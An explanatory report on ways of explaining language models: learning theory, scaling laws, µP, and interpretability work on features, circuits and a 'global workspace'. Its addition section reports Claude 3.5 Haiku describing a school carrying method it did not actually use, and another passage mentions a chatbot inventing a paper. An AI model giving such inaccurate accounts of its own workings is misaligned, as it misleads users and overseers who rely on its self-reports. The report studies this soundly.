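McCoy and colleagues left post-training out of their original analysis, conjecturing that pretraining does more to shape a model because it is much longer. After testing o1, they concluded that a complete account must include every kind of optimisation that developers apply. This is sensible, but it makes the approach harder to test. If researchers can credit good results to reasoning training and bad ones to pretraining, they can explain almost any score. The approach is easier to test when researchers predict beforehand which of two cases will be harder for a model. A proper intervention would train two otherwise identical models on different objectives. The comparison of o1 with earlier models falls well short of this, because OpenAI has not published o1's training details.

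The fact that a model writes one token at a time also doesn't show which objective it was trained for. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* proves a one-to-one correspondence between next-token models and models that score whole texts, which are the natural way to describe the ideal result of post-training. A model can therefore produce its answer token by token even if its developers tuned it for the quality of the complete answer. McCoy and colleagues concede that any system that models the distribution of text would probably favour high-probability text. Their experiments are therefore better evidence that a model is a statistical learner of text than that it learned by predicting the next token.

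Knowing the objective also does not tell us which mechanism a model uses. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model behaves as if it calculated a prior and a likelihood, not that it actually does so. Zhu and Griffiths faced the same problem when models' answers fitted two theories of human judgment. In one, random noise corrupts the samples behind each judgment, and in the other, people combine accurate samples with a prior.

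The objective can still narrow down what a model must represent. To predict the next toss of a possibly biased coin, a model needs only the number of heads and tails so far, not their order. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* argues that the vectors inside next-token models correspond to such summaries, which keep whatever helps predict the rest of the text. Researchers can then look for these summaries inside the network, though the argument does not identify the components that compute them. Some researchers similarly explain in-context learning, where a model improves at a task from examples in the prompt, as Bayesian inference.

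### Lack of ability or conditions of testing?

When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the test may not have elicited it. Cognitive scientists call the underlying ability competence and the observed behaviour performance. Ku and colleagues describe a study in which models chose between gambles. When the models reasoned in writing first, they almost always chose the gamble with the highest expected value. Without written reasoning, their choices were noisy and sometimes did not depend on the probabilities at all.

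McCoy and colleagues mostly used simple prompts, so they claim only that some cases are harder than others, not that a model cannot do them. Models read tokens instead of letters, so they might have failed at ciphers because they could not spell. McCoy and colleagues ruled this out by giving GPT-4 a spelling test of 1,000 words, of which it got 99.9% right.

Rewording the question is another way to separate the two explanations. In the study by Potash, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were equally inconsistent on average. GLM's errors mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging across wordings would remove much of the problem. Gemini's errors varied about as much, but around values other than zero, so averaging would leave some inconsistency, which suggests a more stable cause than an unlucky prompt. Another approach might still get consistent answers from Gemini, since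 Potash used only one way of asking the model to suppose that a source was careful. Longer reasoning seems unlikely to be enough, because for all seven models, the wordings that led to more reasoning on a question did not produce more consistent answers.

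## What learning theory explains

The training objective explains what developers train a model to do, but not why the trained model is useful on new inputs. In principle, a model could do well in pretraining by memorising its training text, but chatbots can also handle sentences that nobody has written before. Researchers call this generalisation, and learning theory is the mathematical study of when and how it happens.

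### The classical answer

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of predicting whether a mango is good from its colour and softness. Each mango already tried is a point on a chart, and a model is a border between the good and the bad. A straight line will rarely separate hundreds of mangoes correctly by luck, so one that does probably reflects a real pattern. A border that can wiggle freely will fit any set of mangoes, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will classify the next one correctly.

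A generalisation bound turns this into a formula. Suppose that training chooses among M possible models using n independent examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the M models satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The true error is how often the model is wrong on new examples from the same source. The square root term is a penalty for choosing from many models. With 1,000 possible models, 10,000 examples and δ set at 0.05, the penalty is about 2 percentage points, so if a model is wrong on 5% of the training examples, we can say with at least 95% confidence that it is wrong on no more than about 7% of new ones.

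For a neural network, the formula gives a bound too large to be useful. A small image classifier with 1.65 million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has about 2 to the power of 53 million possible settings. With 50,000 training images, the penalty is roughly 1,900 percentage points. Theorists call such a bound vacuous because an error rate can never exceed 100%.

The standard defence was that training can reach only a small and simple part of this enormous set. If so, M is much smaller than it looks, and the classical answer still works.

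### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this defence with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks. They trained a network of the size just described on the correct labels, then again with every label replaced by a random one. In the second task there is no pattern to learn, because each photograph's label is assigned by chance.

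| | Correct on training images | Correct on new images |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 86% |
| Random labels | 100% | 10% |

The network memorised all the random labels with the same settings and only moderately longer training. On new images it did no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues got similar results with other networks, and even when they replaced the photographs with random noise. Training can therefore produce models that fit practically any labels, so the set of models it can produce is not simple.

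The experiment also rules out any explanation based only on the network and the training procedure. Both were the same in the two runs, so such an explanation would predict the same accuracy gap between old and new images, but the gaps were 14 and 90 percentage points. Regularisation, which refers to techniques that discourage complicated solutions, doesn't account for the difference either. The network reached the 86% in the table without it, and adding two common techniques raised the figure only to 89%.

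Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the classical bounds are still true, but the guarantees do not cover networks like these, which generalise well anyway.

### Counting bits instead of models

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that theorists had a suitable tool decades ago. Before seeing the data, the theorist gives each model h a weight P(h), with the weights summing to 1, and replaces ln M in the formula, which treats all M models alike, with ln(1/P(h)). If models with shorter descriptions get larger weights, the penalty depends on how small a file can hold the trained model rather than on how many models training might have chosen.

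With 50,000 training images, a network that compresses to 1,000 bits has a penalty of about 8 percentage points, however many weights it had before compression. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels cannot compress that far. Each label is a random choice among ten, which takes about 3.3 bits to record, so the compressed file must hold at least 166,000 bits. The penalty is more than 100 points, and the bound correctly gives no guarantee. A measure based on compression can therefore distinguish the two runs, which is the test that Zhang's group set for any proposed explanation.

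Wilson also argues that the behaviour is not unique to neural networks. He fits data with a polynomial that includes powers of x up to 150, adding a penalty that grows with the power. When the points lie on a line, the fitted polynomial stays close to that line, but the same model can also fit pure noise. He calls this a soft inductive bias, meaning a preference for simple solutions that still allows complicated ones.

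*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) extended the method to text and gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, covering models with more than 800 million weights. The bounds improved as the models grew, which counts against the idea that larger models are just better at reciting their training data. But *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) notes that these bounds held only for heavily compressed variants of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and that these variants produced ungrammatical text. The later paper counts tokens instead of documents as data points, which makes the sample size n far larger, and its bounds reach models with up to 70 billion weights.

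Sterkenburg and colleagues think the appeal to simplicity is still an incomplete explanation. A model that is short in one coding scheme may be long in another, and a compression bound is tight only if the scheme happens to suit the data. Wilson answers that both neural networks and real-world data tend towards simplicity. Sterkenburg's group considers this a substantial assumption about the world and thinks that calling it Occam's razor does not justify it.

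Both sides can be right, because certifying a model is different from explaining it. Once a trained model has been compressed to a small file, the bound holds without assuming that the world is simple, provided that the coding scheme was fixed in advance and the sampling assumptions hold. But the bound doesn't explain why training found a compressible model, and it limits how large the error can be without estimating its actual size. The puzzle is also less acute for language models because, as Wilson notes, many have too few weights to fit all their data perfectly.

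### A formula for average error

Developers planning a large model need an estimate of its error before they pay to train it. They get one from a scaling law, which they fit to the results of smaller training runs. The best-known version comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who also trained a model called Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the usual measure of prediction error. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a large amount of text. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is from having finite data. A and B set the size of these terms,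 and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

Finding the five constants takes some care. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a program starts from each of 4,500 combinations of values, adjusts them to reduce the mismatch with the measured losses, and keeps the best result. One of Hoffmann's three methods disagreed with the other two. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reanalysed 240 of the original data points and obtained this corrected fit:

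L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), the disagreement disappeared once the replication fixed problems with the fitting program and stopped rounding the constants. Rounding matters because the exponents apply to very large numbers. For Chinchilla, rounding b from 0.3658 to 0.37 shrinks the data term by about 11%.

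Chinchilla had N = 70 billion weights and was trained on D = 1.4 trillion tokens. The table compares it with a model four times as large trained on a quarter as many tokens. Training takes roughly the same amount of computation for both, because the number of operations is approximately proportional to N × D.

| | 70 billion weights, 1.4 trillion tokens | 280 billion weights, 0.35 trillion tokens |
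|---|---|---|
| E | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Model term, A/N^a | 0.082 | 0.050 |
| Data term, B/D^b | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| Predicted loss | 1.974 | 1.992 |

The smaller model should do slightly better for the same money. A loss of 1.974 means that the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 14% (the geometric mean). Favoring a smaller model is the sort of advice the 2022 study gave an industry that had been training large models on too little text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* altered the original analysis in several ways and found that the advice still held.

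By the report's tests, this is an impressive explanation of average error. It compresses hundreds of training runs into five numbers and predicts the effect of changing the model's size or its data. But the constants apply only to one family of models and one kind of text, so they are not a sound basis for predicting the loss of a current chatbot.

The average loss also does not show what a model has learned. Suppose that one token in every thousand is the answer to a sum, and that the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 1% to 99%. The model has learned to add almost perfectly, but its average loss has fallen by less than 0.005. A slight improvement in predicting commas could have the same effect. Developers therefore cannot use the formula to predict which abilities a larger model will have, or whether an ability will appear gradually or suddenly.

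No one knows why the exponents are close to 0.35, either. One family of explanations attributes them to the data. Text may require many separate skills, with the kth most common skill needed in proportion to 1/k^1.35. If models learn the most common skills first, the share of text that needs a skill the model lacks would fall roughly as 1/n^0.35, where n is the number of skills learned. This gives the right shape but leaves the 1.35 unexplained, and someone would have to measure it independently. Simon and colleagues list other candidates, including the dimensionality of the data and details of the network and its training, and conclude that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, similarly warns that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without giving its complete cause.

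### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues hope that a theory will eventually explain scaling laws, as Newton's theory explained Kepler's laws of planetary motion. They call it "learning mechanics", and they want it to describe, from first principles, how training unfolds and to make predictions that experiments can check. Classical learning theory mostly gives worst-case guarantees, whereas learning mechanics describes the typical behavior of aggregate quantities, such as the loss, rather than individual weights.

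They offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

- Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. One example is a network of many layers with all the nonlinear parts removed, which learns the strongest patterns in its data first and the weaker ones later.
- Networks become easier to analyse as their layers approach infinite width. Depending on how the weights are scaled at the start, an infinitely wide network either learns new internal representations or leaves its original ones almost unchanged.
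- Some aggregate quantities follow simple laws, as the loss does.
- Theorists can work out the effects of some hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, and separate them from everything else.
- Different systems often end up alike. For instance, image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

A second simple law concerns the curvature of the loss. Training moves downhill on the loss in steps, and the learning rate η sets their length. In a valley with curvature c, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc. If η is 0.1 and c is 15, the multiplier is −0.5, so each step crosses to the other side but lands closer to the bottom. If c is 25, the multiplier is −1.5, so each step crosses and lands farther away. Training moves away from the bottom when c is greater than 2/η, which is 20 here.

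When researchers train a network with millions of weights and compute each step from the whole training set, the sharpest curvature typically rises to about 2/η, the limit for stability in the toy valley, and then stays there. The oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions, which gives theorists a good account of why the curvature stops rising. They cannot yet explain quantitatively why it rises in realistic networks. Developers also train language models on small batches of data, which makes the behaviour more complicated.

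Much of this work depends on what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, the belief that real networks are rough approximations to infinitely large ones. Nobody has proved it or even stated it precisely. Simon and colleagues say it would be refuted if finite size had a benefit, other than saving resources, that could not be obtained any other way.

### Choosing the learning rate for a larger model

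Learning theory's clearest practical success so far is in setting the learning rate. A rate that is too low wastes time, and one that is too high makes training unstable. Developers can try many values on a small model but not on one that costs millions of dollars to train. When a network is set up in the usual way, the best learning rate falls as the layers get wider, so the best value for the small model is too high for the large one.

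A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose an artificial neuron adds up n inputs, each of size 1 and multiplied by a weight. Many training procedures move every weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the error. With a learning rate of 0.001, one step can change the neuron's output by 0.001 × n. In a layer of width 256, this is about 0.26. In a layer of width 8,192, it is about 8.2, which could destroy what the network had learned. Dividing the learning rate by 32 for the wider layer brings the change back to 0.26.

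Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out the full version of this argument in 2021. Their rules, known as the Maximal Update Parameterization, or µP, specify how the starting weights and learning rates in different parts of a network should change with width so that even an infinitely wide network would keep learning new features without becoming unstable. In a later experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, Yang's group trained transformers of several widths on the same text. With the standard setup, the best learning rate fell as width increased. Under µP it stayed nearly constant, so developers could find it on a narrow model, which is cheaper to train, and use it on a wide one.

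This explanation passes the intervention test unusually well, because the theory predicts what will happen to the best learning rate when the network is widened, before anyone trains the larger model. The theory does not yet fully explain why the method works at finite widths, because the mathematics describes the limit of infinite width and does not guarantee success short of it. Recent studies suggest that a few summary statistics of the network stabilize quickly as width increases and largely determine the best settings.

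### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, a rival toolkit, grew out of the work of the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. It starts from the fact that different weights can produce exactly the same behaviour. If a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, the weights 2 and 3 give the same result as 1 and 6. Counting weights therefore overstates how complicated a model is. Watanabe instead measures complexity with the learning coefficient, λ, which is smaller when more of the nearby weight settings work almost equally well.

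In his theory, an ideal Bayesian learner with n examples prefers the kind of solution with the lowest value of approximately

n × (training loss) + λ ln n

Suppose that a crude solution has a loss of 0.3 and a λ of 5, and a more elaborate one has a loss of 0.2 and a λ of 15. With 100 examples, the totals are about 53 and 89, which favors the crude solution. With 1,000 examples, they are about 335 and 304, which favors the elaborate one. The switch happens at around 650 examples, even though neither solution has changed.

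Researchers in this tradition study training as a series of such transitions. The idea is attractive because it connects the shape of the loss to the order in which a model learns things. Its weakness is that the formula describes a Bayesian learner with more and more data, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent, which need not produce the same transitions. Simon and colleagues regard the approach as a different route to their own goal.

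### Is the recipe the explanation?

If theories of training do better than attempts to read the weights, perhaps the explanation lies in training. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue for something like this. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The code specifies the network's architecture, objective and learning rule, and students can understand every line. After training, the network consists of millions of weights that nobody can explain in a comparable way.

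They think the difference comes from the world. A perfect strategy for noughts and crosses fits into three rules, although there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody has found a similar set of rules for Go, and any short list leaves out much that would improve play. Recognising objects is more like Go. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. These facts don't follow from any principle, so a system that uses them has to store them.

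For the same reason, Lillicrap and Kording doubt that brains have a compact description like the temperature and pressure of a gas. Atoms in a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and may carry the effects of a lifetime. They suggest a demanding test for a successful description of a trained network, which is that a programmer could use it to write a powerful network without training it. They do not claim to have proved that trained networks are impossible to understand.

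Lillicrap and Kording's argument is strongest as advice to engineers, who can use the recipe to build a network for a new task but usually can't do so from the weights alone. The recipe explains much less about any particular network. In the random-label experiment, both networks had the same architecture, objective and learning rule, but only the one trained on the correct labels could recognise a cat. The recipe predicts a trained network's behaviour only in combination with the data. They accept this division between short principles and incompressible data. It means that most of what a user would want explained about a chatbot depends on the data.

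They may also have set the standard too high, because a partial description of the trained weights can be useful even if a complete one is impossible. The account of how familiar names suppress refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku is not enough to write the model by hand, but it correctly predicted different answers about two researchers.

### Does the theory reach behaviour?

Critics of learning mechanics say it is too detailed to explain what a model does at a high level. Simon and colleagues reply that theirs is only one of the levels of explanation needed, the one furthest from a model's psychology. They also argue that a theory can be useful long before it covers a whole language model, as the learning-rate result shows.

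The average loss summarizes the wrong thing for explaining how a chatbot behaves. Two chatbots could have the same loss and the same ideal learning rate, while one admits that it does not know Karpathy's papers and the other invents one. A coarser summary of the loss would not distinguish them either. The loss is already a single number for a whole model, and so coarser than any description of the model's character, which is why "too zoomed in" is not quite the right complaint.

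Simon and colleagues concede that their theory will be "too low-level to answer important questions of semantic meaning on its own", and they expect to rely on interpretability research for those questions. Meaningful categories are hard to put into equations. For example, nobody can write down a formula that uses pixel values to separate pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, which is why people train networks to do it.

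Learning theory might eventually explain why particular mechanisms form. If theorists could predict, from the training data and the objective, that a model would come to base its refusals on whether a name is familiar, they would answer much of the criticism of the theory. To do this, they would first need a mathematical definition of a feature, which in this case is the thing inside the model that represents a name as familiar. Simon and colleagues list that definition among their open problems.

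## What features and circuits explain

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" loosely, without a mathematical definition, for a property of the input that the model represents in its activations. They try to give a mechanistic explanation of how features produce a particular behaviour. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, take the term "mechanistic explanation" from the philosophy of science, where it means an account of how parts and their activities, organised in a certain way, produce something we observe. For example, one explains the heartbeat by identifying the chambers, valves and electrical signals and describing how each affects the next.

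Researchers pick a behaviour of a language model and look for features that are active when it occurs. They trace how earlier features strengthen or weaken later ones to find a candidate circuit. Then they change some activations and check whether the output changes as the circuit predicts. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the field's techniques into observing a network and intervening on it, and this method uses both.

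### Finding features

Early studies of image networks found single neurons that respond to particular features, such as curves. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction (a pattern of activity spread over many neurons) and letting the directions overlap.

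Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features, "bridge", "fruit" and "anger". It can give them directions 120 degrees apart. A later layer reads each feature by measuring how far the activations point in that feature's direction. If only "bridge" is active, with a strength of 1, the readings are 1 for "bridge" and −0.5 for the other two. An activation function that turns negative numbers into zero removes this interference. But if all three features are active with equal strength, they cancel out, and the activations are the same as when no feature is active. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once. This is usually the case in text, since most passages are not about bridges, fruit and anger together.

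Researchers try to separate overlapping features by training a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of directions from a large dictionary. Training penalises the autoencoder for reconstructing the activations inaccurately and for using many directions at once. Researchers then label each direction by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

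*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the best-known result, from a 2024 Anthropic study that found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. This feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and reached its highest values only when the bridge was present. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the chatbot about its physical form, the chatbot replied that it was the bridge. This shows that the feature affects the output, but it shows less about what the feature does at ordinary strengths, because the feature never reaches such values without intervention.

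The number of features depends on the researchers' choices. With a larger dictionary, one feature often splits into several narrower ones, and nobody has a principled way to decide which version is right. Williams and colleagues think there may be no right version. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the true way to divide an animal, and a way of dividing a network can likewise be good for one purpose and bad for another. If so, a label such as "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" is partly a product of the dictionary, and researchers have to justify it by what it helps them predict.

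### A network that adds by rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest example of a solved network. The network is a transformer with one layer and 512 feed-forward neurons, trained to add numbers modulo 113, which means that the count returns to 0 when it reaches 113. For example, 60 + 70 gives 130 − 113 = 17. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right.

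It does this by placing numbers on circles and rotating. On a circle with frequency k, the number n sits at the angle wn, where w = 2πk/113, so counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle k times. The network represents each position by the cosine and sine of its angle. It combines the two inputs using a standard trigonometric identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A similar identity gives the sine. For a = 60, b = 70 and k = 14, the angles are 156.1° and 242.1° once we remove the complete turns. The cosines are −0.914 and −0.468, and the sines are 0.405 and −0.884. The cosine identity gives (−0.914)(−0.468) − (0.405)(−0.884), or 0.786. This is the cosine of 38.2°, the angle for 17 on the same circle.

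The network then scores every possible answer c by computing cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. One circle is not enough, because a wrong answer can sit very close to the right one. With k = 14, the number 25 is only 3.2° from 17. The network that Nanda's group analysed therefore mainly used five frequencies:

| Frequency k | Score for 17 (correct) | Score for 18 | Score for 25 |
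|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The real network gives some frequencies more weight than others, but all five waves still peak together only at the correct answer.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing parts of the network with the formulas. They found that 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a simple function of a single frequency. Substituting that function for the neurons' real values left the accuracy unchanged and raised the loss by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the loss much worse. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the parts the explanation ignores were slightly harmful noise. When they erased only the ten directions in the neurons'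 output that carry the five cosines and five sines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

This explanation does about as well on the three tests as any explanation of a neural network has. It covers every possible input, correctly predicts the results of interventions, and reduces the trained weights to a short procedure and five frequencies.

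The circuit also helps explain a pattern in training called grokking. The network memorised its training pairs early, did badly on new pairs for a long time, and then improved abruptly after about 10,000 passes through the data. Nanda's group measured how well the network would do at each stage with only the five frequencies, and found that this had been improving for thousands of passes before the jump. The circuit had formed gradually, and the jump came when weight decay, which pushes weights to be small during training, removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the circuit. The group could not predict when the jump would happen.

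*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier studies had found that different training settings can produce qualitatively different circuits for the same task, so we cannot assume that every network that adds uses this method. But the method is not limited to transformers trained on number tokens. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same identities in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

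*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a network that had learned multiplication uses a few clean frequencies, as in addition, when it is analysed in terms of exponents. When the modulus is prime, every number except 0 is a power of some fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplication had looked much harder to interpret than addition because the networks seemed to use all frequencies at once, but the paper argues that this was an artefact of the analysis. A network can therefore look tangled when it is described in the wrong variables. Mathematicians already knew the right variables for multiplication, but nobody has a comparable theory of when a chatbot should decline a request.

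### Two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the same 2025 study where they gave their account of the Karpathy answer, Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They used attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another on a single prompt.

To make such a graph, they first trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward steps that used a dictionary of features to reproduce their outputs. For each prompt, they froze the attention shares at their observed values, much as Golden froze multipliers, so that the direct influence of one feature on another became a single number. They added error terms to correct for any differences between the substitute and the original model. They then removed weak influences, grouped and labelled the remaining features, and tested the resulting account by suppressing or strengthening features in the original model.

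The graph for 36 + 59 has parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. Another computes the last digit exactly, giving 5 for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. If the first path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

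When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, and separately learned to add by being trained to predict correct answers. Its description is therefore better evidence of what was in the training text than of how it adds.

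The tool often gives much less than this. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are mostly successes. The substitute also copies the original model imperfectly. In a companion paper on the method, Anthropic's researchers found that a smaller research model's substitute, without the error terms, chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. The error terms correct for the difference but don't explain it. Because the attention shares are frozen, a graph also cannot show why an attention step drew on one token and not another. The account of two-digit addition is very short and predicts the results of some interventions, but unlike the account of modular addition, it leaves much of the calculation unexplained.

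### Training models with sparse weights

Another strategy is to train a model that is easier to interpret. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described small transformers trained with nearly all their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. The researchers gave the models simple tasks, such as closing quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and searched for the smallest set of components that could still do each task.

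The resulting circuits were about sixteen times smaller than those from ordinary models with similar prediction error. In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. People can read the whole procedure from the connections.

However, a sparse model needs far more computation than an ordinary one of the same ability, and the sparse models built so far are much weaker than any current chatbot. Gao's group has experimented with linking sparse models to ordinary ones, so that the readable sparse model could help explain the ordinary one. The approach will mostly explain models that nobody uses unless something like this works on large models.

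### The global workspace experiments

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) looks for something between a single feature and a complete circuit. It borrows from neuroscience the idea that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes, and asks whether language models have a similar shared channel. It takes no position on whether models have experiences.

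Their tool also uses Jacobians, the matrices that Golden computed exactly for one text at a time. Gurnee and colleagues average them over 1,000 texts to measure how a small change in a middle layer affects the model's output at that point and later. The average is not exact for any text, but it generalises. For every token in the vocabulary, it gives a direction in the activations that tends to make the model produce that token, either at that point or later. They call combinations of a few such directions the J-space. Applied to a middle layer, the tool lists words that the model has not written but that the activations there tend to make it write.

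Suppose a prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The list includes "spider", even though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They did the same with 50 questions that depend on an unstated intermediate step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to the predicted one in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

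Many directions in the model might carry "spider", in which case swapping any of them would have produced these results. To check, the researchers found each intermediate concept by a different method and split its representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The part inside accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the much larger part outside changed the answer in 28% of cases, and this fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the change from re-entering the J-space.

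The same representation can also serve different purposes. Replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China" led the model to give China's capital, language and continent in response to three different prompts. But the swap worked in only 76 of 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the tool may not capture how the model represents them.

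Some behaviour does not depend on the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the ten most active J-space directions at each position also affected some tasks much more than others. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step dropped almost to zero, while multiple-choice answers and judgments of whether a text was positive or negative hardly changed. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

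This might explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it added numbers. If a model's reports draw on the J-space and its practised arithmetic happens elsewhere, the model would have no access to the method it used. This is speculation, since the two studies used different models and tasks.

The J-space is a very compact summary of the activations. About 25 of its directions are active at a time, accounting for less than a tenth of the variation. It is also incomplete, because the tool finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens and gives mostly meaningless results in the first third of the layers. Anthropic invited outside comments, including from two of the neuroscientists who developed the brain theory. In their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that the paper was still changing during their exchanges with Anthropic,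 partly in response to their questions. Anthropic ran the main experiments itself, on its own models, but has released code that others can use on open models.

### The microprocessor objection

In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of their field to a simulated 1970s microprocessor while it ran three video games, including *Donkey Kong*. They disabled its transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped only one game from starting. Transistors do general jobs such as adding binary digits, and the games happen to rely on different ones, so it would be a mistake to conclude that any of these transistors is specific to *Donkey Kong*. The study shows that an intervention can prove that a part is necessary without revealing what it does.

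This is a good reason to distrust any circuit whose only support is that the model's score falls when researchers delete it. In the best interpretability results, researchers also predict what the new behaviour will be. Replacing "spider" with "ant" should change the answer to 6, and it does, whereas damage alone could have produced any answer. Nanda's group could even replace most of the neurons with a formula and keep the network working, and someone who could do the same with the transistors would understand a good deal about the chip.

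### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

A circuit can pass such tests even when other circuits would also explain the network's behavior. For example, the logical operation "exclusive or" is true when exactly one of two statements is true. A network could compute it as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", and the answers would always be the same.

Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical operations of this sort. The networks were small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found dozens of different circuits that perfectly reproduced one network's behaviour, and a typical circuit had hundreds of possible interpretations as logic gates. The usual criteria could not single out one as correct. If this happens in a network with a handful of neurons, a plausible circuit in Claude could easily be one of many.

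Williams and colleagues would reply that several good descriptions of a mechanism can coexist. That is convincing when one description is more detailed than another, but less so when two circuits disagree about the network's intermediate steps. In that case, researchers should look for an intervention for which the two circuits imply different results. If they find one, at least one circuit is wrong. If no possible intervention separates the circuits, the choice between them may not matter much in practice. Causal abstraction, a formal theory of when a simple model and a network respond to interventions in matching ways, makes such comparisons precise.

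### Complexity and parallel mechanisms

In a 2025 essay, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that the whole approach is misguided. They see language models as complex systems, like the weather, whose behaviour nobody can work out from their smallest parts. They add that years of effort have produced few practical results, and that a model that takes up terabytes may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They would rather study models from the top down, starting with how a model represents whole concepts and learning to control those representations.

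Williams and colleagues reject the charge of reductionism because a mechanism can have parts of any size, and the small ones have no special status. They are right about this, and the J-space is a good example, since "France" is a high-level concept and the researchers tested it without tracing individual neurons. But their argument does not address the complaint about results, which only better results could answer. The J-space example also partly supports Hendrycks and Hiscott, since the work looks a lot like the top-down research they recommend.

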